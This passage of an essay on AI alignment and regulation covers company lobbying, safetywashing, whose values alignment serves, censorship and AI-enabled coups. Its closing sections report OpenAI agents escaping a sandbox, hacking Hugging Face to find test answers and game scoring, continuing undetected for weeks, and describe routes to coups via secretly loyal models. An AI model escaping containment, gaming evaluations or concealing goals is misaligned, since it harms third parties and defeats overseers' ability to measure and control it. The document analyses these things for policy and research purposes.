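Newsom's reasons for the veto also fit poorly with the diversion claim. He objected that SB 1047 regulated models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He rejected a bill on catastrophic risk with an argument similar to the critics' own, that rules should depend on how AI is actually used.

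Newsom has since moved toward SB 1047, the bill he rejected. After the summer's incidents with rogue AI agents, he ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules that revive parts of the bill, according to Kuang's *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (2026). CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* reports that the order does not yet require a way to shut models off but asks experts to consider one, along with independent audits. LAist's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reports that in November he published wider recommendations, including a "kill switch" for dangerous releases.

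### OpenAI's record

OpenAI was lobbying against strict rules before its leaders signed any statement about extinction. *TIME* reported in June 2023 that the company had sent European officials a paper in September 2022, while they were negotiating the AI Act. OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, though people could use it in high-risk ways, and that general-purpose models should not automatically have to meet the requirements for high-risk systems. A campaigner in Brussels told the magazine that OpenAI was in effect asking officials to trust it to regulate itself.

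The paper made its case by playing down the danger, so it does little to show that OpenAI used talk of catastrophe to weaken the Act. It is good evidence for Mulgan's "feint", though, because in May 2023 Altman told a Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most capable models.

In August 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, arguing that the bill would slow innovation and that the federal government should handle the risks it addressed. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to shield companies from state AI laws in return for a voluntary partnership with the federal government, citing competition with China. Two months later Altman told senators that it would be disastrous to require government approval before companies released a model, although he had recommended something very similar in Senate testimony two years earlier.

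California's SB 53 was mild enough that an executive who wanted a weak law to distract from stronger regulation should have welcomed it. But in August 2025 OpenAI wrote to Governor Newsom, asking California to treat companies as compliant if they had signed a safety agreement with the federal government or the European code of practice. A company that wanted safety work to replace state law would do almost exactly this. OpenAI welcomed SB 53 after Newsom signed it, and in December it supported the softened version of New York's RAISE Act.

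One episode suggests a harder attitude toward regulation. In October 2025 Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said OpenAI had subpoenaed his private messages about SB 53, a state bill Encode was supporting. OpenAI answered that it wanted to know whether Musk, who was suing the company, was behind its critics. That may be true, but it doesn't explain very well why the company would ask for messages about a state bill.

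When laws on catastrophic AI risk came up, OpenAI opposed the strict one and tried to replace the duties in the lighter one with agreements it had already made. None of this looks like a company steering legislators' attention toward catastrophic risk. Its warnings about danger seem to have been separate from its lobbying.

### Anthropic's record

Anthropic has supported more regulation than its rivals, usually after asking sponsors to weaken their bills. In July 2024 it asked the author of California's SB 1047 to remove the state's power to sue over poor safety practices before any harm had occurred. Legislators largely made that change, along with several others. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he said he was not certain.

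Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it, and noted that the bill would formalise practices that it and other leading developers already followed. It was less supportive of the RAISE Act as New York's legislature first passed it, and Jack Clark, one of its founders, criticised the bill as too broad. The company supported the version that Hochul signed.

In June 2026 Anthropic publicly told Congress not to block state AI laws without passing a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risk, according to *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (Sunil, 2026). In October *Politico* published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress, which let outsiders compare its public position with its private requests.

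*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The harm would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model. Companies could pay the evaluators who checked their models, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. The draft would override some state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting, but leave child safety and civil rights laws in place.

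AI safety advocates were the angriest critics. Calvin said the draft made him "viscerally angry". Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act already before the House, that it arguably made a dangerous release even harder to prevent, and that passing it could forestall stronger rules. Charlie Bullock of LawAI warned that unlicensed evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price.

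Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, replied that the draft bill put ideas the company had promoted for months into legislative text, that its thresholds came from California law, and that the government would keep its other national security powers. He promised clearer wording on what states could still do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes the reply at length and rejects most of it. He thinks the government has to be able to take a model down before arguing about it in court, because some AI accidents can't be undone.

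The draft is better explained by sincere warnings that also suit the company than by a bluff. It includes a power to block models, which a company trying to escape regulation altogether would not have written into its own bill, but it makes that power harder to use than a company that put safety above its commercial interests would have. The gap between the draft and Amodei's public warnings was large, though it narrowed after the criticism. In November Amodei wrote that a federal law should be "primarily" a floor, that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that compliance should not protect companies from liability for harm (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

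### Companies that call the danger exaggerated

The companies most opposed to AI regulation mostly dismiss talk of catastrophe, which suggests that such talk is not the industry's main defence against rules. Meta opposed SB 1047, and Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist at the time, was among the best-known scientists to dismiss the risk of extinction. Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm also fought the bill, wrote in 2023 that fear of AI was a moral panic and that some of the people spreading it hoped to profit from the resulting rules.

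AI companies mainly argue against regulation by saying that rules slow innovation, help China and burden small firms. Some technology companies also still cast doubt on evidence of harm, as tobacco companies did. Kayser-Bril mentions a trial in March 2026 at which experts for Meta and YouTube argued that there was too little evidence to blame the companies for addictive design.

So a company can fight a law without predicting doomsday. Other companies' warnings may still help Meta by filling the news and diverting attention, even though Meta publicly disputes those warnings.

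### The companies on both sides of the 2026 elections

AI money in the 2026 elections went to two opposing camps through super PACs, American political committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. These super PACs spent $79 million across 68 congressional seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

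Leading the Future wants light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws. Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife are also among its biggest donors. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, July 2026) describes Leading the Future's aims as blocking state rules and punishing the lawmakers who push for them. Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and received $1 million from Amodei. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave millions more to a related nonprofit on condition that it did not spend the money on elections.

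Leading the Future and Public First had their biggest fight over a law on catastrophic risk, the RAISE Act. Alex Bores, who co-authored it, ran for Congress in a Democratic primary in New York City. By Stan's account, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge, who worked from federal records, puts the total at $21.3 million, which is still more than two fifths of what the two networks spent in that year's primaries. Bores lost, but Leading the Future did not get an opponent of such laws elected, because the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

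If the AI industry wanted legislators to focus on catastrophe, it would not spend millions to punish a legislator for working on it. That spending doesn't prove that Public First's donors are free of self-interest, though. Anthropic, one of those donors, already follows most of what the RAISE Act requires, so the law costs it little and might cost a less careful rival more.

Both networks were less active in the general election. Only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general election races, according to an analysis Sledge published a few days before the vote. Campaign finance observers told him the committees had noticed how unpopular AI had become. In October even Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

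### Voluntary steps in the autumn of 2026

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September 2026, did part of what Barrett asked for four days later. In it, Amodei argued that companies must slow the rate at which models become more capable. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked another company's systems without anyone asking them to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet.

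He proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, which bank supervisors sometimes get. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would try to reach an agreement that included authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step at once, whether or not other companies did the same.

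The agreement among companies needs government help because competitors who jointly decide to hold back a product may break antitrust law. Stoller's suspicion is most plausible here, because an agreement to train more slowly could save each company billions of dollars in spending on the race as well as reduce the risk of disaster. Amodei himself says one benefit of a coordinated slowdown is that it would not sacrifice commercial advantage.

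On November 30 he went further, calling in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) for a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, limit how fast AI can improve itself, and pace frontier development. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He said its main purpose was to improve security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted it.

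OpenAI had paused training twice by then. *Axios* reported in August that the company had stopped some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company said it had also halted training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The second pause shows some caution, but a company that feared only lawsuits would also pause after a fault like that.

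It is unclear how much time such pauses gain, because rivals keep working during the delay, and so do Anthropic's own researchers on smaller experiments. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) called Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but wanted a pause in AI research as soon as possible, followed by an attempt at an international agreement. Lifland, who writes for the AI Futures Project, which studies how soon powerful AI may arrive, thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Amodei considers a full stop "infeasible and undesirable".

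### How to tell restraint from a way of avoiding law

The critics' demands are in tension. Barrett wants companies to restrain themselves while Congress writes rules. Mulgan says that self-regulation has never been adequate for a powerful technology and criticises Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for proposing it. Together, these demands can make a company look as if it is stalling when it asks for a law, and as if it is trying to prevent one when it acts without waiting. Critics therefore need to say what a company could do to show that it is not trying to escape regulation.

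The most useful test of a voluntary measure is how the company responds when a legislature tries to make it compulsory. In March 2025 OpenAI offered voluntary cooperation as a reason to override state laws, which was an attempt to replace those laws. In September 2026 Anthropic adopted outside evaluators and asked governments to require them of every frontier company. That request counts in its favour, though a request in an essay commits the company to little. It would be stronger evidence if Anthropic supported a bill requiring evaluators it could neither choose nor pay.

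Outsiders cannot easily tell whether Anthropic would have started training in November anyway, or whether it was also short of chips. Embedded evaluators could tell them, if they are free to publish. But Anthropic can still end the arrangement, and companies have dropped such promises before. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on superintelligence. *Fortune* reported in May 2024 that the team never got close to that amount, and by then OpenAI had disbanded the team. In February 2026, *TIME* reported that Anthropic had dropped its central pledge not to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safeguards were adequate.

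Amodei replies that good practice spreads without enforcement. He says people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice tell the companies they turned down why, and those companies then take an interest in the practice. This may well happen with practices that attract staff, but it's harder to see how a practice that makes a company lose its lead would spread this way.

Karpf is therefore right that nobody can enforce these promises. But he goes too far in saying that the people who make them don't believe government should intervene, or want it only to adopt what industry leaders have agreed on. More than 100 current and former employees of the leading AI companies publicly supported SB 1047, while OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it.

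If the promises made in the autumn were meant to prevent regulation, they have had little visible success. Newsom issued his order six days after Amodei's first essay and proposed his kill switch two months later. The Senate's talks on a federal bill stalled in September, but because of the senators' own disagreements and the Senate calendar. Barrett notes that Altman and Musk quickly endorsed Amodei's call for a slowdown, but Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals for federal rules have had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

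### Safetywashing

Safetywashing means presenting work that mainly improves or advertises a product as safety work. The word is modelled on greenwashing, in which a company exaggerates what it does for the environment. Safetywashing is the part of the argument about corporate motives that applies most directly to alignment research, because the research itself, rather than a speech about extinction, makes a company seem to need less supervision.

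A company can present general progress in AI as progress on safety without being dishonest. In 2024, Richard Ren and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety and several universities used standard tests to give each of many language models a single score for general ability, then checked how closely the models' results on safety tests followed it. Results on several supposed measures of safety, including one of truthfulness, rose closely with general ability, while results on others, including some tests of social bias, did not.

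Suppose a company's new model scores 75 on a truthfulness test, up from 60 for the old one, and that other models with the same increase in ability typically gain 14 points. The company can truthfully announce a 15-point improvement in safety, although greater ability would explain 14 of those points. A legislator who reads the announcement has no easy way to know that.

Much alignment work helps both safety and the company's business, which makes safetywashing hard to identify. Researchers developed training on human preferences partly to make AI systems do what people want, and it then helped turn language models into products that hundreds of millions of people use. A commercial benefit therefore doesn't prove safetywashing. A better sign is a safety claim that omits how the model compares with others of similar ability, or that relies on tests only the company can run.

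## Would an aligned AI still serve whoever owns it?

If a company's alignment research is sincere and succeeds, the company can make its AI pursue almost any goal, and everyone else has to live with the goal it picks. Hibbard made this objection in 2003. It concerns what successful alignment would achieve, so it applies whether or not alignment takes money or attention from regulation.

### Aligned with the operator or with society

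In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) distinguish direct alignment from social alignment. A system is directly aligned when it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, meaning whoever creates, runs and controls it. It is socially aligned when its goals are consistent with those of society, including everyone it affects. A system can be directly aligned without being socially aligned when it produces externalities, which are effects on people who did not agree to them and receive no compensation.

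Suppose a warehouse company buys software to rank job applicants and tells it to favour people who will take little sick leave. The software learns from old personnel records that applicants with long gaps in their work history take more sick leave, often because they have had a serious illness, so it ranks them last. The software has followed its instructions correctly and the company gets the lower costs it wanted, but people recovering from cancer lose jobs they could have done. Other applicants fill those jobs, so the number of people in work may not change. But if most employers in a town use the same software, the same people will struggle to find work anywhere.

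Better direct alignment will not help applicants who have been ill. Suppose the software also marks down people who took parental leave, which the company never intended. Engineers would improve its direct alignment by correcting this, but also by making it better at predicting sick leave, which the company did intend. The second change would leave applicants who have been ill worse off than before.

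You can't always tell from a system's behaviour which kind of alignment has failed. In one of Korinek and Balwit's examples, a developer called Mark builds a recommendation system to keep people on a social network, and it increases political polarisation. If the polarisation dismays Mark, he gave the system too narrow a goal, and direct alignment has failed. If he finds out and carries on, only social alignment has failed. By this test, ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025 was mostly a failure of direct alignment, since OpenAI withdrew the update that caused it. But Schneier and Sanders (2026) point out in *Separating AI’s Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* that major models still flatter people far more than humans do, and that developers choose to train models that please users.

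Schneier and Sanders also describe an AI assistant that saves a doctor time. The doctor could spend that time listening to patients, or the managers could give the doctor five times as many patients and fire four colleagues. The software might be identical in both cases. Schneier and Sanders conclude that the remedies are antitrust enforcement, taxes on profits, and wider legal duties for companies.

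Korinek and Balwit also propose governance measures, including bans, taxes, rights to sue, and impact assessments modelled on those for new roads and airports. They recommend rules for AI systems themselves as well as for the people who run them. In the warehouse case, many countries already forbid employers to discriminate against disabled people, but a rejected applicant rarely learns the reason. An inspector could submit the same application to the software with and without the gap and compare the rankings, which is harder to do with a human recruiter.

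### Whose values count as society's?

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* similarly distinguishes satisfying one person's preferences from satisfying the combined preferences of many. *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?* (2022) objects that people in any group larger than one are not aligned with one another, so aligning AI with "humans in general" is very hard. The difficulty is partly mathematical. Suppose three equally large groups rank the ways a chatbot could respond when someone asks which side is right in a political dispute.

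| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Give an answer | Explain both sides | Refuse |
| B | Explain both sides | Refuse | Give an answer |
| C | Refuse | Give an answer | Explain both sides |

Two thirds of people would rather the chatbot answer than explain both sides, two thirds would rather it explain both sides than refuse, and two thirds would rather it refuse than answer. Every option loses to another, so the chatbot has no majority choice to follow. Korinek and Balwit cite the economist Kenneth Arrow's proof that the only general way to combine individual rankings without problems of this kind is to let one person decide everything.

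They propose a less demanding standard. People agree on some choices, such as that a chatbot should not help someone poison a neighbour, and a socially aligned system has to respect those. On other choices, society may leave operators free to decide, or may need politics to resolve the conflict. Until a conflict is resolved, the owner decides what the system does.

Researchers usually avoid the problem by measuring preferences. Smart and colleagues found that 82% of the 94 alignment papers they studied treated preferences as a stand-in for values, typically by asking raters which of two answers they liked better. Where papers gave the number of raters, it was usually below 100. One of the most influential papers, on training GPT-3 to follow instructions, acknowledges that its method aligned the model with the preferences of "mostly our labelers and researchers". Another argues that researchers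 can try to avoid "egregiously catastrophic outcomes" without first agreeing on human values. That argument is reasonable where the danger is extinction, which almost nobody wants, but it doesn't help the warehouse applicants, who disagree with the employer about what the software should do.

### Are companies already misaligned machines?

In December 2017 two science fiction writers, Ted Chiang and Charles Stross, argued that badly aligned machines already exist in the form of companies. *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (Chiang, 2017) begins with Elon Musk's example of an AI that picks strawberries and destroys civilisation to cover the Earth with strawberry fields. Such a machine pursues its goal whether or not the goal is good. Chiang thought technology companies behave the same way because markets don't reward managers for questioning their companies' goals. He found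 it ironic that people hoped to make future machines friendly when nobody had aligned Facebook or Amazon with the public good. He wrote that friendly AI was "simply more fun to think about" than regulating an industry.

In *Dude, you broke the future!*, Stross (2017) called companies "very old, very slow AIs". A company may exist to make cars or beer, but if it doesn't bring in money, it will go bust or a competitor will buy it. So companies with different purposes all pursue revenue, just as machines with different goals would all have reason to acquire resources. A company can replace any employee, including the chief executive. It also lobbies to change the law when that is more profitable than selling more cars.

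The comparison works well for goals, but companies are much easier to control than a superintelligence would be. They take months or years to do most things, which gives courts and legislatures some chance to respond. They act through people, who can refuse, resign, talk to a journalist or back a law that their employer opposes. Some AI company employees did this last thing when they supported SB 1047. A court can also fine a company or break it up. Stross admits that companies have several goals at once, including the wishes of whoever is in charge, and Chiang admits that the people who run them can ask whether a goal is good.

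If companies are like slow AIs, their history supports regulating AI over giving it better values. Stross credits the law with making cars much safer. In the 1930s brakes on all four wheels were optional, and in the 1950s seat belts were not standard. But he also describes failures of regulation, since regulators often come from the industries they regulate and can be slow. The European Court of Justice ruled that Uber was a taxi service eight years after the company started. If governments struggle to control companies, they should worry more about AI, which is faster, so the analogy also supports research on making AI safe by design.

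If Chiang's analogy between companies and AI fails, it fails because companies consist of people who fear fines and prison. The law can then influence companies in a way it can't influence software, and a government can regulate them without any theory of machine values. The case for regulation holds whether or not the analogy does. Oddly, Chiang ends by asking companies to wake up and reconsider their priorities, which is closer to making them friendly than to regulating them.

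### A toolkit for censors

Alignment methods can also serve an owner who wants to control what other people know. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, argue that the methods are indifferent to purpose. A technique that stops a chatbot from explaining how to build a bomb can stop it from discussing a massacre. They go through the places where an owner can intervene:

- **Training data.** An owner can remove a subject from the text a model learns from. This costs a great deal but goes deepest, because the model never learns the facts.
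- **Later training.** An owner can pick raters who share its politics, or rewrite the guidelines that a model learns to follow. Rewriting guidelines is easier than collecting new ratings.
- **Use.** An owner can change the hidden instructions that accompany each conversation, or add a filter that blocks finished answers. This costs little and takes effect at once.

Most of their evidence comes from China. Chinese rules from August 2023 require AI-generated content to reflect "socialist core values". The regulator reportedly makes companies test each model with 20,000 to 70,000 questions and prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that it must refuse, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Chinese chatbots refuse to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre of 1989. Censorship also spreads through training data, so even some Western models censor their answers when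 prompted in simplified Chinese.

Their example of a private owner is Musk, who said he would "fix" answers he disliked from Grok, his company's chatbot. In 2025 Grok began repeating claims of a white genocide in South Africa, which the company blamed on an unauthorised change to the chatbot's hidden instructions. Later an instruction to be "politically incorrect" led to antisemitic answers and praise of Hitler. These episodes caused a scandal because the method was crude. With better alignment methods, an owner could give a chatbot a political slant that few users would notice.

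Ball and Hackemann show that censors use the same methods as safety researchers, but not how much less censorship there would be if those researchers had never published. Governments can also block foreign chatbots, as China does. Alignment methods make it possible to build a domestic chatbot that censors and is still useful enough for people to want it. Ball and Hackemann do not want alignment research to stop, because badly aligned chatbots have been linked to suicides and could help terrorists. They recommend competing models, independent audits, and standard tests for political bias and missing information.

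### Would solving alignment be enough?

In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) argues against the idea that researchers could solve alignment once and then relax. The argument has three steps. In the second and third, Großmann grants for the sake of argument what was denied in the step before.

1. **Nobody has defined the target.** People's values conflict and change, and AI systems may themselves change the values by which people later judge them. Someone who calls a system misaligned whenever things turn out badly has made a claim that no evidence could refute.
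2. **Even with a fixed target, nobody can guarantee that a system will hit it everywhere.** For sufficiently general programs, mathematicians have proved that no procedure can decide in every case whether the program has a given property, such as never causing harm. Monitors miss things, and training rewards an imperfect measure of what people want.
3. **Even systems that hit the target can do harm together.** Großmann cites an experiment with models trained to follow Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how its models should behave. Teams of these models achieved business goals better than single models but did worse on the constitution's own ethical principles.

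The proofs in the second step are less damaging than they sound, because they only rule out a method that works for every possible program. They also apply to ordinary software, and engineers still build reliable flight controls by writing programs simple enough to check. Großmann accepts that narrow alignment problems may be solvable, and has a better argument about scale. A model that goes badly wrong in one conversation in a million will do so 1,000 times a day if it has a billion conversations a day.

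The third step bears most directly on regulation. Großmann's example is predictive policing, in which software sends officers to places with more recorded crime. With more officers present to see crime, the police record more of it, and the software then sends even more officers. Each decision looks sensible given the data. Noticing the problem requires watching the whole city, so a company that tests one model at a time will miss it. The experiment with teams is weaker support, because nobody showed that the models were well aligned before they began to work together.

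### Losing influence gradually

In the cases so far, an owner gets what it wants at other people's expense. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a process in which AI systems do as their designers intend and almost everyone, perhaps including the owners, ends up with no influence. It goes roughly as follows:

1. Economies, cultures and states mostly give people some of what they want, though nothing guarantees this.
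2. They do so partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because they need people's work. For over a century about 60% of American national income has gone to pay for labour.
3. If AI replaces that work, people lose wages, strikes lose their force, and a government that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens.
4. AI systems also pursue whatever the economy already rewards more effectively than people did, including things that are bad for people.
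5. The losses reinforce one another, since companies that gain economic power can use it to influence laws and public opinion.
6. Eventually people can no longer command resources or change the outcome, even to keep themselves alive.

This can happen without any machine rebelling or anyone planning it, because a manager who keeps human staff out of principle loses business to one who doesn't. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think it isn't enough to align each system with its designers' intentions, and they admit that nobody has a concrete plan for stopping the process.

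In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that the account includes only feedback that makes things worse. People notice what is happening to them, interpret it and organise. Fear of losing control could start a political conflict long before the machines are capable enough to cause the loss. The Senate refused in 2025 to block state AI laws, which gives this objection some support.

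Kulveit and colleagues also expect resistance, but think it will weaken as people's labour matters less. The two accounts are consistent if resistance is strong now but fades later. In that case, a law protecting workers' bargaining power, or the public's control over government, would be much easier to pass while employers still need workers.

### Coups that need fewer people

An AI system that obeys one person perfectly has excellent direct alignment but could be extremely dangerous. In April 2025 Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought published *AI-Enabled Coups*. They start from the fact that nobody can seize a country alone. A plotter needs soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the state running, and both can refuse. In August 1991 a coup in Moscow failed partly because an elite KGB unit would not storm the Russian parliament.

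If AI systems can do the work of soldiers and officials, someone plotting to seize power needs fewer willing people. Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this could happen. A head of state could replace officers with systems that are openly loyal to the leader rather than to the law. A company executive could train a secret loyalty into models that a government later uses in its army. Or a few people could have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or designing weapons.

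This is speculative, since no one has yet used AI in this way to take over a country. But each route depends on alignment succeeding. A general with unreliable robots, for example, would still need human soldiers. The proposed precautions combine rules with technical work: AI systems should refuse to help with a coup, outsiders should check models for hidden loyalties, and no small group should have the strongest models to itself. Checking for a hidden loyalty is itself an alignment problem, because the auditor has to find a goal that somebody trained the model to conceal.

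### The public needs alignment too

Defenders of alignment research can accept most of this and still reply that an AI nobody can align would serve neither its owner nor the public. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to a METR report that Großmann quotes, one agent noted that the attack was outside the "intended scope" of its task, then joined in because other agents were doing it. OpenAI did not want the attack, and a publicly owned laboratory with the same agents would have had the same problem.

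Laws governing AI also depend on alignment. Suppose a legislature requires hiring software to ignore applicants' illnesses. Engineers then have to make the software disregard illness and indirect clues to it, such as gaps in a work history. If they can't, the government can ban the software but can't get a fair version. The stakes would be higher with a superintelligence, because a public that fully controlled the company that built it would still lose everything if the machine escaped control.

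The reply shows that alignment is necessary, but this doesn't mean alignment deserves more effort than regulation, because a censor or a plotter needs alignment too. Whether a further advance in alignment helps the public depends on who can use it and what the law lets them do.

Some alignment researchers also want to align AI with humanity's values rather than its owner's. Yudkowsky's collective volition, the 2004 proposal that Hibbard criticised, is social alignment by Korinek and Balwit's definition. Others would align AI with principles chosen by a fair process. Großmann objects that this replaces the problem of finding the right values with that of defining a fair process. That is still some progress, because democracies have long argued about fair procedures.

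In the one small trial of public input so far, held in 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, and trained a model on the result. Anthropic decided which of the public's suggestions to adopt, and later added a principle on respect for disability rights to the rules for its commercial models.

### What published rules settle, and who could enforce them

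Anthropic published a new version of Claude's constitution in January 2026. OpenAI publishes a similar document, the Model Spec, which ranks the company's rules first, then the instructions of businesses that build on its models, then those of users. Both documents are more open about whom the AI is meant to be aligned with than most of the papers that Smart and colleagues read.

Anthropic's constitution tells Claude to refuse to help any person or group seize illegitimate power, even if Anthropic asks. A business that uses Claude can restrict what Claude does but can't turn it against the basic interests of the people it is talking to. However, when people with authority over Claude disagree about safety, Anthropic's official decision-making has the final say. The constitution attributes this to current laws and norms, which make Anthropic responsible for the model, rather than to any special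 wisdom on Anthropic's part.

The job applicants in the warehouse example are neither Anthropic's customers nor Claude's users, so their main protection under the constitution is that Claude is meant to weigh harm to third parties, using its own judgment. The constitution covers Anthropic's general-purpose models but not all its specialised ones, and training may fail to produce the behaviour it describes. Anthropic can also rewrite the constitution, and Ball and Hackemann point out that written guidelines are among the easier things for an owner to change.

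Competition limits what one company's rules can achieve. In a passage quoted in *Ted Chiang on the Risks of AI* (Schneier, 2023), Chiang predicted that most companies would prefer AI that pursues shareholder value above all else to AI constrained by somebody's principles. If Claude refused to rank applicants by their health, the warehouse company could buy from another supplier, so only a rule that binds every supplier would protect the applicants.

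A government could make such a rule, but governments are powerful institutions too. China requires by law that chatbots reflect socialist core values, which is nominally a form of social alignment. The danger is smaller when the law covers only matters on which people broadly agree, such as discrimination and coups, and when independent courts can strike it down. Public ownership is another possibility. Schneier and Sanders praise Apertus, a model that Swiss public institutions trained on licensed data with a public supercomputer. Apertus is much less capable than frontier models, and a public owner also has to decide whose values the model should follow.

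A legislature could also let companies write the rules for their own models and hold them to what they publish. It could require companies to give notice before changing the rules, and let auditors test whether the models follow them. A company could still publish rules that favoured itself, but its customers and competitors could read them.

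## When do alignment research and regulation help each other, and when do they compete?

Whether alignment research and regulation help or hinder each other depends on the harm, the kind of rule, and how much effort already goes into each. A law that lets auditors test whether a company's models follow its published rules is useless if nobody knows how to run the test, and alignment researchers can develop one. But the company can also show legislators the same researchers' results as evidence that the law is unnecessary.

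### A formal test

Let *A* be the effort put into alignment, *G* the effort put into governance, and *V*(*A*, *G*) the harm they prevent together. The cross-derivative ∂²*V*/∂*A*∂*G* measures how much an extra unit of effort on alignment changes the value of an extra unit of effort on governance. It is positive if the two are complements, negative if they are substitutes, and zero if neither affects the value of the other.

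Suppose a donor has ten units of effort to divide. The table gives the harm avoided under three different assumptions about *V*.

| Alignment, governance | *V* = *A* × *G* | *V* = *A* + *G* | *V* = *A* + *G* − *AG*/10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9, 1 | 9 | 10 | 9.1 |
| 8, 2 | 16 | 10 | 8.4 |
| 5, 5 | 25 | 10 | 7.5 |
| Cross-derivative | +1 (complements) | 0 (independent) | −0.1 (substitutes) |

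Multiplying *A* and *G* suits a harm that people can prevent only with both. A law against hiring software that penalises illness does little if no inspector can tell whether a program does so. Adding them suits separate harms. For example, a city can ban its police from using facial recognition without help from alignment researchers. The last column suits a disaster that either alignment or governance could prevent alone. Each unit of alignment adds ten percentage points to the chance that alignment prevents it, and governance works the same way. Splitting the ten units between them wastes effort if both succeed, so the donor does best to put all ten into one.

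Alignment and governance work can complement each other and still compete for a fixed budget. If the harm avoided is *V* = *A* × *G*, where *A* and *G* are the units spent on alignment and governance, a donor who starts with nine units of alignment and one of governance raises *V* from 9 to 16 by moving one unit to governance. The alignment researchers still lose that unit. If the donor had started with two units of alignment and eight of governance, the same reasoning would favour moving a unit to alignment. Someone who believes the two are complements may therefore have the strongest reason to move money from the one that has more to the one that has less. At present that could well mean moving effort to governance, since technical safety researchers far outnumber the people in the field who press for laws.

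The calculation assumes that the donor can change *A* without affecting *G*, but the diversion claim denies this. Suppose the harm avoided is *V* = *A* × *G*, five units go to each, and a sixth unit of alignment reassures legislators, who then drop one unit of governance. The harm avoided falls from 25 to 24, even though the two are complements. So the effect of alignment research depends both on whether it makes laws work better and on whether it leads to fewer laws.

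The answer also depends on the regulation. A permanent worldwide ban on superintelligence, if it held, would make research on aligning a superintelligence much less valuable. A ten-year pause might make the research more valuable, because researchers would have time to finish it before anyone needed the results.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack. The tests ran in a sandbox, which is supposed to have no connection to the outside world, but agents built on the models escaped and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

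About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, and concluded that they were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. METR, which investigated in August, thought they were mainly trying to find out how OpenAI would score the test. The wider episode involved about 1,200 agents. According to Semafor's *OpenAI hack shows emergent AI risks* (2026), they justified the "sacrifice" of individual agents for the good of the "collective", and two later generations continued their work undetected for weeks.

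This was an alignment failure, because OpenAI wanted an honest measure of its models' abilities and the agents tried to get a good result in ways it had not intended. According to the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop, OpenAI concluded that alignment had failed as much as security had, and traced the behaviour back to May.

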